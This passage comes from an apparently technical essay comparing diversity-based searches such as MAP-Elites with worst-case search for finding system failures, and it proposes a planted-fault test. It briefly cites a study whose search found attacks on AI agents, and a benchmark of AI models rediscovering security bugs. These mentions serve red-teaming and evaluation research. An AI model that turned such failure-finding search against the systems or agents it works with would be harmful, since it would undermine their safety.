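The proof shows that this advantage can be very large, but not that it is common. Qian and colleagues constructed the hard versions for the proof, and their descriptor counts exactly what a good solution has to build up step by step. The proof also concerns the best solution found, not the number of kinds of solution.

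### Elites that share structure

The best solutions in different cells may be similar to one another, in which case a good solution for one cell is a good starting point for others. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, call the part of the search space that contains the elites the elite hypervolume. They describe its shape with two numbers. If $E$ is the set of elites and each elite consists of $n$ values between 0 and 1, then

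$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{|E|\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i} \min_{j \ne i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{|E|^2 \sqrt{n}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Spread is the average distance to the nearest other elite, and similarity falls as the average distance between all elites grows. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, the largest possible distance, puts both on the same scale. For example, if four elites with two values each sit at the corners of a square with sides of 0.1, their spread is 0.07 and their similarity is 0.94. If the same four elites form two close pairs in opposite corners of the space, with 0.1 between the elites in each pair, their spread is still 0.07, but their similarity falls to about 0.5. When spread is low, high similarity therefore indicates one cluster and low similarity indicates several.

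Vassiliades and Mouret measured how close together the elites were on a mathematical test function, a simulated robot arm with 12 joints and a simulated six-legged robot. The elites moved closer to their nearest neighbours on all three tasks as the search went on. They formed a single region on the first two tasks but seemed to split into several clusters on the third.

To use this structure, they changed how MAP-Elites makes mutants. For an elite $x_i$ and another random elite $x_j$, the mutant is

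$$x' = x_i + \sigma_1\, \mathcal{N}(0, I) + \sigma_2\, (x_j - x_i)\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The first random term changes every value slightly, and the second moves the mutant along the line between the two elites. Vassiliades and Mouret set $\sigma_1$ to 0.01 and $\sigma_2$ to 0.2. Suppose two elite rooms differ only in lighting, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. The mutant's lighting then typically changes by about 0.12, and everything else by only about 0.01. The search therefore mostly varies the features in which the elites differ.

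On the test function, this mutation reached a higher best score in 10,000 trials than ordinary random mutation reached in 100,000. The gain was smaller on the six-legged robot, where the elites were less alike and this mutation filled about 7,270 cells, compared with 6,700 for ordinary mutation.

These elites were good robot movements, and nobody has shown that failures share structure in the same way. If they do, a failure in one cell would help locate failures in others and speed up the search, but many failing cells might also have the same cause. A tester could calculate spread and similarity for the failing inputs in an archive. If those inputs formed one tight cluster, that would suggest the archive holds fewer kinds of failure than its coverage implies.

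### Where the advantage disappears

Searching for diversity helps least when improving the score already leads toward the goal. Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, also argue that researchers usually compare quality-diversity with too weak a baseline, a search on a single score that adds up several sub-goals and loses information about each. In a maze, for example, one robot may have the right horizontal position and another the right vertical position. A search with several objectives would keep both robots, so it would stay varied without any descriptors.

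Their paper proposes this comparison without running it, but *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) tested the idea with lexicase selection, which chooses parents by checking the objectives one at a time in random order. This method outperformed MAP-Elites on a deceptive maze, where only the version with a single objective failed to reach the goal. It also got a higher QD-score, the measure that MAP-Elites is designed to raise. So if diversity search beats a single-objective optimiser, that doesn't prove the archive was necessary.

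The search can also fail when the range of possible behaviours is huge. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that novelty search may then spend most of its trials in regions that never lead anywhere useful. Lehman and Stanley's experiment without outer walls showed this problem. The number of features in the descriptor matters less. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path, or 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the walled maze without significantly more trials.

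Very coarse descriptors can also work if they group only similar behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot ended in, novelty search took about three times as many trials but still solved the maze. The fitness score, which can group robots that end far apart, was a much worse descriptor. The Go-Explore study got a similar result with AI agents. Its search found all six attacks when it described the agent's state only by the names of the tools the agent had used, and none when it used more detailed descriptions. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule.

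MAP-Elites can't use a score to guide its search if the score stays flat until the system fails. This happened in Cart Pole, where random testing found a failure sooner than MAP-Elites did.

### When worst-case search is enough

Sometimes one failure settles the decision. If a company has promised not to release a robot that can hit a person at more than walking speed, one confirmed case is enough to stop the release. Finding a hundred more kinds of collision would help the company fix the robot but would not change that decision.

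A worst-case search is also likely to find that case in fewer trials, unless the problem is deceptive. MAP-Elites picks every filled cell equally often, so if 100 cells are full, one trial in 100 starts from the worst failure found so far. If improving that failure takes 50 mutations of it, a worst-case search needs about 50 trials and MAP-Elites about 5,000. The difference is smaller when mutants of other elites land in that failure's cell.

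Developers can also repeat a worst-case search after each repair, which may reveal many kinds of failure one after another. This takes more computation when each repair involves retraining, and the search may return to the same failure if a repair is incomplete. A fair comparison should still include this method, because it is a natural way to use a worst-case search.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem gives a guarantee for training that minimises worst-case regret, and it covers every mix of levels from the same space. Filling an archive gives no similar guarantee, because each cell may contain many failing inputs that the search never tried. But the theorem applies only if training achieves low worst-case regret, and methods that estimate regret on a sample of levels can't confirm this.

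### A test with planted faults

Researchers could compare the searches directly if they knew in advance which faults a system had. A planted-fault test could work like this:

1. A team that designed none of the searches builds several faults into a working system. In the delivery robot, one fault might make it misjudge the distance to glass in dim light. Some faults should depend on features that the searches use as descriptors, and others should not.
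2. Each search gets the same number of trials and the same failure score, but no information about the faults. The rivals include random testing, a worst-case search that restarts after each failure, and a search with several objectives.
3. The team reruns each failing trial with one fault switched off at a time. If the failure disappears, that fault was needed to cause it.
4. Each search scores one point for every planted fault that caused at least one of its failures. The team counts this once for all trials and once for the results the search kept, since a strong failure can push a weaker one out of its cell.

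Random testing sets the baseline. If a share $p_i$ of random inputs triggers fault $i$, the expected number of faults that $N$ random trials find is

$$\sum_i \left( 1 - (1 - p_i)^N \right)$$

The table shows this for four faults and 5,000 trials.

| Share of random inputs that trigger the fault | Chance that random testing finds it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
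| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

Random testing would find about 2.4 of the four faults on average. Any reasonable search will find the two common faults, so the test needs mostly rare faults. It also needs many runs, because finding a rare fault depends partly on luck.

A brief literature search found no published study that planted faults in a system and compared a diversity search with a worst-case search. *CatchBench* (2026) comes close in that it plants faults in recorded runs of AI agents, for example by making a step depend on an outdated version of a file. The location of each fault is known in advance, so the correct answer does not depend on any detection method. But the benchmark scores tools that look for the fault in a finished run, not searches that try to make an agent fail.

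*CatchBench* also shows how hard it is to validate such a test. For one type of fault, a detector with the necessary information located the planted fault every time, but the benchmark still rates that part as undetermined because it lacked a strong enough positive control.

Real faults that developers have already fixed can serve the same purpose. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) asked AI models to rediscover security bugs that public fixes link to Anthropic's Mythos model, with the answers hidden. The models started from the relevant part of the code instead of searching a whole system such as Linux. They often committed early to a plausible bug that was not the target. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each produced 16 candidates, so the main difficulty was choosing the right one.

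An automatic checker sometimes confirmed a bug other than the target and rejected one that resembled the target, so people matched the results to the fixes by hand. According to the study, a search can also look successful if its researchers report only the best candidate, so reports should include the number of attempts and candidates, the cost and the wrong findings.

The same rules would suit a contest between searches for varied failures and searches for the worst one. A search may also find a real fault that nobody planted. The team should record such faults separately instead of counting them as errors, since finding unlisted failures is a large part of the reason to search widely.
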